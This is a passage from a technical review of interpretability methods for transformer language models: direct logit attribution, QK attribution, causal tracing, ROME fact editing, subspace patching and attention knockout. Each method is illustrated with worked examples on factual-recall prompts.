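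Direct logit attribution can also make components look important when their effects cancel out. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons clear space in the residual stream by writing the negative of what is already there. If one head added 3 to the logit of " basketball" and a later head removed it, the method would attribute +3 to the first and −3 to the second, even though their combined effect on the logit is zero.

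### Splitting the attribution by source token

A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it reads, so its direct attribution splits the same way. The share that comes from position $j$ is

$$\text{DLA}_{h,j}(t) = \frac{A_{\text{end},\,j}\,(W_{OV}\,x_j)\cdot u_t}{\sigma}$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector the head reads at position $j$, after the normalisation at the start of the layer. Chughtai and colleagues introduced this split and added up the shares over the tokens of the subject and over those of the relation. L22H15 gives the following on the Jordan prompt:

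| Token | From "Michael Jordan" | From "plays the sport of" | Whole head |
|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 0.397 | 1.026 | 1.427 |
| games | about 0.27 | 1.082 | 1.354 |
| sports | 0.344 | 0.990 | 1.340 |

(The figure of 0.27 is the difference between the other two numbers in its row. For " basketball" the two parts add up to 1.423, and the tiny remainder presumably comes from the tokens before the subject.)

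The relation alone would put " games" ahead of " basketball" by 0.056, but the subject favours " basketball" by a larger margin, so " basketball" ends up ahead. L22H15 thus makes two separate contributions to the answer, which the attribution for the whole head had merged into one number. On the Colosseum prompt, by contrast, L23H22 adds 0.960 to the logit of " Italy" from the subject and only 0.304 from the relation.

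The 1.026 from the relation tokens reflects information about Jordan as well as about sports in general, so the 0.397 is only part of the contribution from information about Jordan. Other athletes show this. For the baseball player Mike Trout, the relation tokens give " baseball" 0.603, just behind " games". For the American football player Tom Brady, they give the highest value to " football". The words "plays the sport of" are the same each time, so the vectors at those positions must already contain information about the athlete.

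Chughtai and colleagues tested this by stopping all but the last of the relation tokens from attending to the subject. For Brady, " football" then fell from first place to tenth in the contribution of L22H15's relation tokens, as one would expect if the information had leaked. For Jordan, " basketball" rose from second place to first. Across 18 combinations of head and prompt, the correct answer's rank fell in 11, rose in three and did not change in four. The average drop was 167 places, nearly all of it due to one combination in which the answer already ranked below 22,000th.

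The split therefore shows which position a head read from, which may not be where the information originated. Chughtai and colleagues consider it reasonable for short prompts but possibly misleading for long ones, where models can store information on intermediate tokens.

They also plotted each head's subject share against its relation share, and used the ratio of the two to sort heads into subject, relation and mixed heads. L22H15 is a mixed head. They call the boundaries, 10 to 1 and 1 to 10, somewhat arbitrary.

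### The OV circuit as a probe

The split attribution depends on how much attention the head happens to pay. To see what a head could extract from "Jordan", Chughtai and colleagues set its attention to one on the subject's last token, $s$, and read off the result:

$$\text{probe}_h(t) = \frac{(W_{OV}\,x_s)\cdot u_t}{\sigma}$$

They use the last token because earlier layers collect facts about the subject there. Because $x_s$ does not depend on the relation, one probe covers every question about Jordan. The heads give quite different answers:

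| Head | Top tokens for Michael Jordan |
|---|---|
| L22H17 | basketball, NBA |
| L21H9 | basketball, shooting |
| L17H2 | USA, America |
| L18H14 | Chicago, Illinois |
| L17H17 | Jordan, Nile |

L17H17 specialises in countries, and it seems to treat the surname as the Middle Eastern country. The probe can also show how broad a head's speciality is. L21H9 gives the sport for many athletes, but its top word for the Colosseum is " fight".

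Setting the attention to one is reasonable for a head that always attends strongly to the subject. It would be misleading for L22H15, because the probe would omit the relation tokens, which contribute more than twice as much support for " basketball" as the subject does. The probe also cannot show whether a head ever attends to the token, so a head could map "Jordan" to " basketball" perfectly under the probe but never attend to "Jordan" in practice.

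### Fewer numbers to read

These methods mostly describe a vector in words. In GPT-2 small, projecting a vector onto the vocabulary turns 768 numbers into 50,257 scores, and information is lost when a person reads only the top few. Information that later heads need, but that does not correspond to a next word, may not appear among them. Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and unembeddings mostly use a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for such information. Chughtai and colleagues note that heads with several functions generally write common attributes more strongly than rare ones, so rare words are also less likely to appear among the top scores.

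A full table for an OV circuit, with every token as input and every token as output, would have about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues summarised it using its eigenvalues. If the table $M$ and a combination of tokens $v$ satisfy $Mv = \lambda v$ with a positive $\lambda$, attending to those tokens makes the same combination more likely, which is a form of copying. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mainly copied. But even when all of a table's eigenvalues are positive, attending to some tokens can make those same tokens less likely.

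Plots reduce vectors to two numbers instead. The axes may have a meaning chosen in advance, like the subject and relation shares, or a method can calculate them. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most and plots each vector's position along the first two:

$$z = \big(p_1 \cdot (x - \bar{x}),\; p_2 \cdot (x - \bar{x})\big)$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average vector and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two directions. *AttentionViz* (2023) plots words from many sentences in a shared space for a head's queries and keys, the vectors whose dot products determine its attention scores. Such a plot can reveal a pattern across many prompts, whereas a single attention map covers only one. But a GPT-2 head's queries have 64 dimensions, so a plot of the first two principal components drops the other 62. A direction with large variation also may not affect the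 output.

Learned features are the third option. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, approximates the residual stream as

$$x = \sum_a f_a v_a + b + e$$

where $f_a$ is the strength of feature $a$, $v_a$ is its direction, $b$ is a constant and $e$ is whatever the dictionary fails to capture. A feature can stand for something no single word expresses, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". In exchange, the researcher has to trust the dictionary and the labels, and leave $e$ unexplained.

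### Attention scores as pairs of features

Features make it possible to explain why a head attends where it does. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, call their method QK attribution. They replace the vectors at both positions with their features and multiply out the score:

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_a \sum_c f_a(i)\, f_c(j)\; v_a^\top W_{QK}\, v_c \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}$$

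Each term pairs a feature at the reading position with a feature at the position being read. On the Jordan prompt, a pair such as "about to name a sport" and "athlete" might have a large positive term.

In one of their examples, the prompt mentions an Aunt Sally in its first sentence and breaks off after the word "Aunt" in its second. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, continues with "Sally". An attention map would show that some heads attend to the earlier "Sally", but not why. QK attribution shows that these heads combine a search for any name with a more specific search for the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers stopped the heads from matching the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", the model predicted generic names for aunts instead.

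They had to do this in about 3–10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough, so they suspect that later heads started attending to "Sally" when the first ones stopped. The picture correctly showed what one head did, but many heads could do the same job.

To measure how many heads carry information from one feature to another, Kamath and colleagues also calculate each head's "loading":

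$$\text{loading}_h = f_s\, f_t\,\big(v_t^\top W^h_{OV}\, v_s\big)\, A^h_{ts}$$

Here $s$ is the source feature, at the position the head reads, and $t$ is the target feature one layer later, at the position the head writes to. The loadings of all the heads in the layer add up to attention's part of the connection, so a function that several heads share appears as several substantial loadings. This comes closer to showing a distributed unit than any picture of one head, but redundant heads would produce the same pattern.

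In another example, the model checks a fact. It says yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. The researchers found one group of heads that attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched and another that did so when they clashed. Replacing the yellow feature with the red one in these heads' input flipped the answer. Boosting the output of a single head could also flip it, and boosting several had a stronger effect.

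QK attribution explains a head's attention scores, but not its final attention weights. Softmax makes each weight depend on the scores at all positions, so a head may attend to "Jordan" mainly because every other token scored low. Those scores are available, but a person still has to look through them to find the ones that mattered.

### HeadVis

A single prompt can make a head look more specialised than it is. When Chughtai and colleagues ran 10,000 other factual prompts through Pythia, L22H15's top words included "television", "radio", "broadcast" and "payment" as well as sports. HeadVis, a tool Luger and colleagues released in 2026, is meant to show how a head behaves across a large collection of text. A user picks a head from a scatter plot of summary measures, looks at the texts where it is most active and runs QK attributions on any pair of tokens. HeadVis also has OV attributions,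 which pair features at the attended token with features the head writes.

Their simplest example is a "fuzzy" induction head in Claude 3.5 Haiku. An ordinary induction head continues repeated text. If A was followed by B earlier and A appears again, it attends to B and predicts it. The fuzzy head does this with rhyme. In one poem it attends from "gleam" back to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not occurred before. The leading feature on the query side is an "ea" sound at the end of a line, which matches a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. Only the QK circuit is fuzzy; the OV circuit, as in any induction head, turns "this is a line break" into "predict a line break". A standard score for finding induction heads misses this behaviour because it counts only exact repetitions.

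A second head performs three unrelated tasks. It links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, links the parts of long words, and attends from one line break to the previous one to help measure line width. PCA plots of its queries, keys and outputs each showed three separate clusters. But when the researchers tried different years in the same sentence, they found that the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, which neither the attention maps nor the feature pairs had revealed.

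The plots were less helpful for a head that picks out the right option in multiple-choice questions. Its activations formed one continuous cloud. Its feature pairs differed from text to text but seemed to follow a common template, in which the head attends to content the model has already marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues guess that the head has a single, very general job, but they could not define it precisely enough to test this.

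The hardest example was a head that attended to places in ways that seemed arbitrary. The researchers wrote their own sentences to test it and found that it attends to the odd one out. They generated 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one does not. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city.

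In ordinary text the pattern was much harder to see. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a", and this head was reacting to the mismatch between the two countries. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. As with the relation tokens in the Jordan prompt, the word at a position did not reliably indicate what information was stored there. The researchers believe they have explained only part of what this head does.

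### Direct effects and shared work

Direct logit attribution measures how much a head adds to the answer's logit in the original run. Removing the head would also change later computation, even when no other head is affected. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) demonstrates this with L11H10, a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. Ablating it can affect only the final layer normalisation, which offsets part of the drop in the logit.

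Suppose that before normalisation the head adds 2 to the score for " basketball", everything else adds 8, and the scale $\sigma$ is 2. The logit is $(2 + 8)/2 = 5$, and the head's share is $2/2 = 1$. If removing the head shortens the final vector enough to reduce $\sigma$ to 1.8, the logit becomes $8/1.8 \approx 4.4$. It therefore drops by about 0.6, less than the head's share of 1.

The gap between direct and total effects can be much larger for heads that work through others. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) found 45 components, 32 of them heads, whose direct effects accounted for almost all of the performance of Chinchilla, a large DeepMind model, on multiple-choice questions. The researchers then patched each component to measure its total effect, which matched the direct effect "only somewhat". The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller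 total effects. L24H18 had a large total effect, mostly because it influenced later heads that choose the correct letter.

Looking at heads one at a time can also be misleading. In the toy model where two heads shared three skip-trigrams, neither head ranked the third answer first. Direct attributions can be added across heads, and adding those two would have revealed the answer. But GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three, and a researcher has to know which to add and on which prompts. Attention patterns are even harder to combine because each head applies its own softmax.

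An unreadable picture does not prove that a head shares its work with other heads. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* lists three possible explanations: the head may have several jobs, it may be part of a distributed circuit, or the researcher may have divided up the computation in the wrong way. The paper studies transformers trained on sequences with several independent hidden factors, where the correct computation is known. The models represented the factors in separate directions of the residual stream, but the task did not require separate heads for each factor. It fixed only the heads' total contribution for each factor, which could be divided among them in different ways.

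## Causal tracing of facts in GPT-2 XL

Interventions can also find components that work through others, which direct logit attribution can miss. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known interventions on facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They looked for the layers and token positions where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact, and concluded that the recall happens mainly in MLP layers. If they are right, an MLP layer retrieves Italy from "Colosseum", and the attention heads then only have to move it to the end of the prompt.

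### Three runs of one prompt

Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that needs only one prompt. An example is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". The model processes it three times:

1. In the clean run, the researcher changes nothing and saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings, so the model can no longer reliably tell which building the prompt is about.
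3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher resets one activation to its clean value. The model computes everything after it as usual.

If "Seattle" becomes likely again in the third run, the restored activation carried information that the noise had destroyed. With $P(o)$ as the probability of the correct word, the total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of one activation are

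$$\text{TE} = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o), \qquad \text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

Meng and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on 1,000 facts that it completed correctly. The correct word had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and about 8.5% in the corrupted run, a total effect of about 18.6 percentage points.

Two places stood out when they restored the residual stream one vector at a time. One was the final token in the last layers. This was no surprise, because the model reads its prediction from there. The other was the last token of the subject, in the middle of the network. Restoring the vector there at layer 15 brought back 8.7 points, almost half of the total effect. (Figures in the appendix imply a smaller effect at this site, about 6.5 points.)

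The researchers next restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer made almost no difference, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP layers raised the correct word's probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with only 1.6 for attention layers. Attention was more important at the final token, where restoring ten attention layers around layer 32 raised the probability to 16.5%, about 8 points above the corrupted run.

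Another experiment tested whether recall depended on the MLP layers. The researchers restored the residual stream at the subject's last token as before, but froze the later MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring an early layer now had almost no effect. The restored vector identified the Space Needle, but the frozen MLP outputs could not change in response. Restoring a later layer still had an effect, because the restored vector already included the outputs of the MLP layers before it. When the researchers froze attention instead, they saw no such difference between early and later layers.

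From this they proposed that the middle MLP layers receive a vector that identifies the subject, then add facts about the subject to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers copies the accumulated facts to the final token. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any given fact equally well.

The pattern holds on average, but some facts depart from it. On a prompt about the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not the last word of the name. The word "Electric" had little influence on the model's prediction of where Mitsubishi Electric is headquartered.

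### A score for a patch

An indirect effect of 8.7 points means little without the total effect of 18.6. Researchers therefore often divide one by the other. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, do this with the difference between two logits:

$$s = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

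If the clean prompt is about the Colosseum and the corrupted one is about the Louvre, $D$ is the logit of " Italy" minus the logit of " France". A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the preference for " Italy". The score can be negative or exceed 1.

With invented numbers, let $D$ be 5 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1 after restoring some activation. The score is

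$$s = \frac{1-(-3)}{5-(-3)} = 0.5$$

The same patch looks stronger if the score uses probabilities. If " Italy" and " France" were the only possible answers, the probability of " Italy" would be 99.3% in the clean run, 4.7% in the corrupted run and 73.1% after the patch, which gives a score of 0.72. A weaker patch that raises $D$ only to −1 scores 0.25 on logits and 0.23 on probabilities. That is half the first patch's score on logits, but only about a third of its score on probabilities.

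Measuring probability can also hide heads that work against the correct answer. In the name-completion task, Zhang and Nanda swapped a name in the prompt, which left the original answer with a probability of 3%, so a head that lowers this probability could reduce it by at most 3 percentage points. They missed L11H10 in GPT-2 small, a head known to work against the correct name, when they measured probability, but found it when they measured the logit difference.

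### Restoring an activation and corrupting it

Causal tracing puts a clean activation into a corrupted run. A researcher can also put a corrupted activation into a clean run, but Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two methods are not symmetric. The first tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the answer, and the second tests whether it is necessary for the answer.

They illustrate the difference with two components, A and B, that feed a third. In one circuit the third component needs both of them, and in the other either is enough:

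| | Restore only A in a corrupted run | Corrupt only A in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both needed | No effect | Answer lost |
| A or B enough | Answer restored | No effect |

Redundant heads are like the second circuit, because restoring either one reveals their role, while corrupting them one at a time does not. The toy heads that shared a third skip-trigram are closer to the first circuit, since restoring just one of them would not restore the prediction.

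Heimersheim and Nanda also imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word breaks the circuit. But a researcher who restores one component at a time finds only the neuron. Its clean value already reflects everything that came before it, while restoring the head still leaves "Peace" missing.

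The vector at layer 15 is analogous to this neuron. Its clean value contains the results of all earlier layers, so its large effect shows that much of the necessary information is available by layer 15, but not that layer 15 retrieved the fact. This is why the experiment with frozen MLP outputs is important to Meng and colleagues' argument.

### Noise or another name

The noise in causal tracing produces embeddings that never occurred in the model's training. Swapping the subject for a similar one avoids this, because the corrupted prompt is then an ordinary sentence. Zhang and Nanda tested whether the choice of corruption affects the result. They assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". Both prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens, and GPT-2 XL gave the correct answers an average probability of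 49%. They corrupted the subject with noise or a swap, then restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at the subject's last token.

Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, much like the one Meng and colleagues had reported, but after a swap the peak hardly stood out. In repeated comparisons with different numbers of layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than after a swap.

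Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms as well as removing information. Their evidence comes from the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small. On normal prompts, the heads that copy the answer give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. After a swap, they attend in the same way but to the other name. After noise, they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the outputs of the earlier heads that direct this attention brought the score back to 1.04 after a swap but only to 0.49 after noise, so the noise had probably damaged something else too.

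The gap may also arise because noise hides everything about the Eiffel Tower, including the fact that it is a landmark, whereas a swap with another landmark hides only what distinguishes the two. MLP layers that add general information about landmarks could therefore have an effect only after noise. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Zhang and Nanda also found the gap when they measured logit differences, and general information should raise the logits of " Paris" and " Kyoto" by similar amounts.

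They do not claim that the results with noise are illusory. When they tested addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the bias went the other way, and swapping the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did. The amount of noise also matters. Meng and colleagues found that the total effect was too small to trace anything when the noise had the same spread as the embeddings instead of three times that spread.

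How much the subject's last token stands out depends partly on the measure. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers and compared the last subject token with the tokens in the middle of the subject. With a swap, the last token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle ones in probability, but only 1.22 times in logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect in logit difference.

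Restoring several layers at once made the peak higher too. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring neighbouring MLP layers together with the sum of the effects of restoring each one separately. Like Meng and colleagues, they corrupted the input with noise and measured the effect in probability. The highest joint effect was 1.40 times the highest sum for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers produced a weak peak or none.

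They offer two explanations. A block of restored layers may stop corrupted information from passing through, which a single layer cannot do. Or the layers may carry out an important step that no single layer can perform, in which case the recall would be spread over several MLP layers, much as a shared attention unit would be spread over several heads. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct, so a peak at layer 17 in a ten-layer plot describes the whole block, not layer 17 alone.

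### Editing a fact with ROME

Meng and colleagues had a second argument for their account. If the middle MLP layers store facts, a researcher should be able to change a fact by changing the weights there. Their method for this is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

ROME changes $W$, the second of an MLP layer's two matrices, which turns the layer's hidden values $k$ into its output. It treats $W$ as a memory in which $k$ is a key that identifies the subject and $Wk$ is the value stored under it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it replaces the value for the Space Needle's key $k_*$ with a new value $v_*$:

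$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The researchers used Wikipedia text to estimate $C$, which measures how keys usually vary. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k$, which is small if $k$ has little in common with $k_*$. In an invented example, $C$ is the identity matrix and $k_*$ is $(1, 0)$. The edit then has its full effect on the key $(1, 0)$, 60% of that effect on $(0.6, 0.8)$ and none on $(0, 1)$.

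ROME computes the key at the subject's last token, averaging over texts with different random openings. To find the value, it searches for an MLP output that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty limits how much this output changes the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a", so that the model should still describe the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

The researchers tested ROME on 7,500 false facts from CounterFact, a dataset they built for the purpose. For each edit they checked the original prompt, paraphrases of it, and prompts about similar subjects whose answers should stay the same. These are three of their results for GPT-2 XL, in per cent of cases:

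| | No edit | Fine-tuning | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer more likely than the old one | 22.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| The same, on paraphrases | 24.7 | 87.9 | 96.4 |
| Old answer still more likely for similar subjects | 78.1 | 40.4 | 75.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also inserted the new fact, but it often changed the answer for similar subjects. ROME mostly avoided this. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had worked with "a fellow physician", but the field it gave for the physicist Robert Millikan did not change. But an edit works in only one direction. Changing the Space Needle's location to Paris does not change the model's answer when the prompt begins with Seattle and asks for the city's landmark.

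Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and edits around layer 18, close to the peaks from causal tracing, carried over best to paraphrases. Meng and colleagues took this agreement to confirm their understanding of where and how the model stores facts.

### Traced layers and edited layers

The agreement was between averages over many facts. If editing works because it changes the place where a fact is stored, it should also work best for each fact at the layers where tracing finds it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. ROME and a related method edit layers 4–9, but causal tracing placed many of the facts outside that range, for example in layers 1–3 or 16–20.

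They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. At layer 6, ROME's default layer in GPT-J, facts with a stronger trace were no easier to edit. The correlation between trace strength and edit success was −0.13 there and close to zero in most other layers.

Hase and colleagues then tried to predict ROME's success across layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Tracing probably added so little partly because there was little variation to explain. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last.

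Hase and colleagues found much the same with other measures, which used paraphrases and similar subjects, and with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and other editing methods. They also made the editing task more like causal tracing, for instance by erasing or strengthening a fact instead of replacing it. In the version closest to causal tracing, they edited the model to give the correct answer even when the subject was noisy. Tracing was most informative there, but it explained only about 3% more of the variance than the choice of layer did.

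Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. An edit in one layer can then override what the model has accumulated in others. Meng and colleagues similarly conjecture that the middle MLP layers are interchangeable. If they are, a successful edit at layer 18 cannot show that the original fact was stored there. Hase and colleagues still think causal tracing can show where a representation carries a fact. They say it revealed the role of early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, but did not identify the best layer to edit.

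### Patches that open a dormant path

Activation patching can also replace just part of a component's output. This would be useful for studying attention units that share a head. In the simplest case, the researcher chooses a direction $v$ of length one and copies only the activation's value along it:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a + \big(v^\top a_{\text{source}} - v^\top a\big)\,v$$

Even if this switches the answer from " Paris" to " Rome", the model may not store the landmark's city along $v$. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that $v$ may instead combine two other directions. The first, called disconnected, differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output. The second, called dormant, could affect the output but has the same value on both prompts, so it normally plays no part in choosing between the two answers.

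Their smallest example is a network that returns its input unchanged. It turns a number $x$ into the hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, then outputs twice the second value plus the third. The first value is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in the activation from a run on 5, along the direction halfway between the first two:

$$(1, 0, 1) + \frac{5-1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}, \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}, 0\right) = (3, 2, 1)$$

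The output is now $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as if we had replaced the signal itself, but the third value is still 1. The patch took the difference between the two runs from a value that the network ignores and transferred it to one that the network normally leaves at zero.

In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer maps 3,072 hidden values to 768 output values, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in the MLP of layer 8 to switch the model's answer in the name-completion task, although the earlier study of that circuit had found no significant role for this layer. Patching along the direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. The reduction was only 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, and patching the entire MLP activation slightly strengthened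 the preference. They also found a direction with a larger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random matrices, which could not contain anything the model had learned about names.

The same thing happened with factual recall. Trained directions changed the model's answer from one landmark's city to another's, but the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction or patched the whole MLP activation.

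This may also explain why ROME succeeds at layers where tracing does not find the fact. A rank-one edit and a patch along one direction both compute a single number from the MLP's activation and add a multiple of a fixed vector to its output. Makelov and colleagues found that a closely related intervention along one direction could approximate ROME edits across a wide range of GPT-2 XL's middle layers. The intervention lost practically all of its effect without its disconnected part. An edit may therefore work by creating a new path through the layer, whether or not the fact was stored there.

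Patching along a direction can still give a sound result. The researchers trained another direction for the name-completion task, this time in the residual stream after layer 8. Patching along it reduced the preference for the correct name by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average. When they kept only the part of the direction that affects the name-copying heads' queries, the reduction was still 127.5%. Every earlier update at that position passes through the residual stream, so no signal could bypass the patch as it could bypass the MLP.

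Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition of an illusion is so broad that it covers even intuitive and desirable explanations. They also argue that the practical cases are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The original paper offers some support for the first objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in their small network are arbitrary, because rotating the hidden values turns the supposedly illusory direction into the one that carries the signal. They reply that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components. Even so, the dispute is mainly about what to call these directions. Both sides could accept that a successful patch is weak evidence if patching the whole component has no effect.

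### What remains of the localisation claim

Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, although attention in the first layers at the subject's last token seemed more important there than in GPT-2 XL. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to Mamba, a language model without attention heads. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) uses causal tracing on a two-layer model and edits the first MLP layer because it scored higher. Hase and colleagues have questioned using causal tracing to choose which layer to edit.

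The best-supported part of the claim is that information about the subject builds up at its tokens before the model uses it at the end of the prompt. Zhang and Nanda's results weaken the more specific claim that a narrow band of middle MLP layers supplies this information, because they show that the height of the peak depends on the noise, the measure and the number of layers restored together. But on factual prompts they tested MLP outputs rather than the whole residual stream, and they did not repeat the experiment with frozen MLP layers. ROME adds little support, since it also works where tracing does not find the fact.

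The late attention site has attracted less criticism, but it is much less precise. GPT-2 XL has 25 heads per layer, so restoring ten attention layers at once restores the combined output of 250 heads and cannot show what each head contributes.

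## Blocking attention to find where an attribute is extracted

Restoring ten late attention layers showed that attention at the final token matters, but not which words it reads or what it brings from them. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied these routes by cutting them. They used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, all of which the model completed correctly. Their account of recall has three steps:

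1. The vector at the subject's last token gathers many attributes of the subject.
2. Information about the relation reaches the final token.
3. Late attention heads extract the requested attribute from the subject's vector.

Meng and colleagues proposed that late attention copies facts the MLP layers have already retrieved. In the newer account, attention must also select the right fact.

### Attention knockout

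Attention knockout blocks attention from one position to another in chosen layers. On the Colosseum prompt, a researcher might stop the final "of" from attending to any token of "Colosseum". If $s_{ij}$ is a head's attention score for positions $i$ and $j$, the knockout adds a mask before the softmax:

$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j(s_{ij} + M_{ij}), \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if blocked} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

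A score of −∞ becomes a weight of zero. Geva and colleagues did this for every head in a window of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and measured the relative change in the answer's probability:

$$\Delta = \frac{p_{\text{blocked}} - p}{p}$$

If the probability of " Italy" fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the change would be −60%. Repeating the test with the window centred on each layer in turn shows at which layers the prediction depends on the connection.

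Blocking the subject's tokens lowered the probability by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the other tokens before the final one, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. When the researchers let the final token attend to only one of the subject's tokens, the prediction usually held if that was the subject's last token, and otherwise typically lost 50–100% of its probability.

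Blocking some words also increases the head's weights on the others, because the weights still have to add up to one. A drop therefore does not necessarily mean that the blocked words held the missing information. In the earlier example, the head had a weight of 0.6 on "Colosseum", 0.3 on "country" and 0.1 on the rest. With "Colosseum" blocked, the other weights rise to 0.75 and 0.25, so the head loses the subject but also reads "country" two and a half times as strongly.

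Blocking the first token of a prompt usually hurt the prediction, whatever the token was. This is probably because first tokens often act as attention sinks, so blocking one would force heads to put a lot of attention elsewhere. When Geva and colleagues left the first token unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%, but the two peaks remained in the same order.

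A small drop is also hard to interpret. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes a form of self-repair inside a single head, in which removing one attended position barely changes the output if other attended positions hold similar vectors. Information can also reach the final token indirectly. Chughtai and colleagues found facts about an athlete at the relation tokens, where the final token could get them without attending to the athlete's name.

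Information may also have crossed in a layer outside the window. Wider windows make this less likely, but they are less precise. Knockout across nine layers of GPT-2 XL blocks the connection in all 225 heads, so it cannot show how many heads the model needs. Geva and colleagues found the same two peaks with most windows from one to 21 layers, except that blocking the relation tokens in a single layer of GPT-2 XL had no clear effect. *VLA-Trace* (2026), which applies knockout to models that control actions, treats a connection as distributed if blocking it everywhere is destructive but blocking it in any narrow window has a mild effect. Redundant layers that could each carry all the information would produce the same result.

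*Paths Not Taken* (2025) reports a similar pattern, with drops in layers 10–20 for both English and non-English prompts. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) adapts the method to Mamba and finds patterns similar to those in transformers. It warns, however, that knockout does not show what information passes through a connection.

### Attributes at the subject

Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the subject's last token to find out what information the final token could get from the subject. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top-scoring tokens for Iron Man included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". To score such lists automatically, they retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs for each subject and removed common words and short fragments, which left about 1,150 candidate tokens on average. The attributes rate is the share of the lens's top 50 tokens that appear among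 the candidates.

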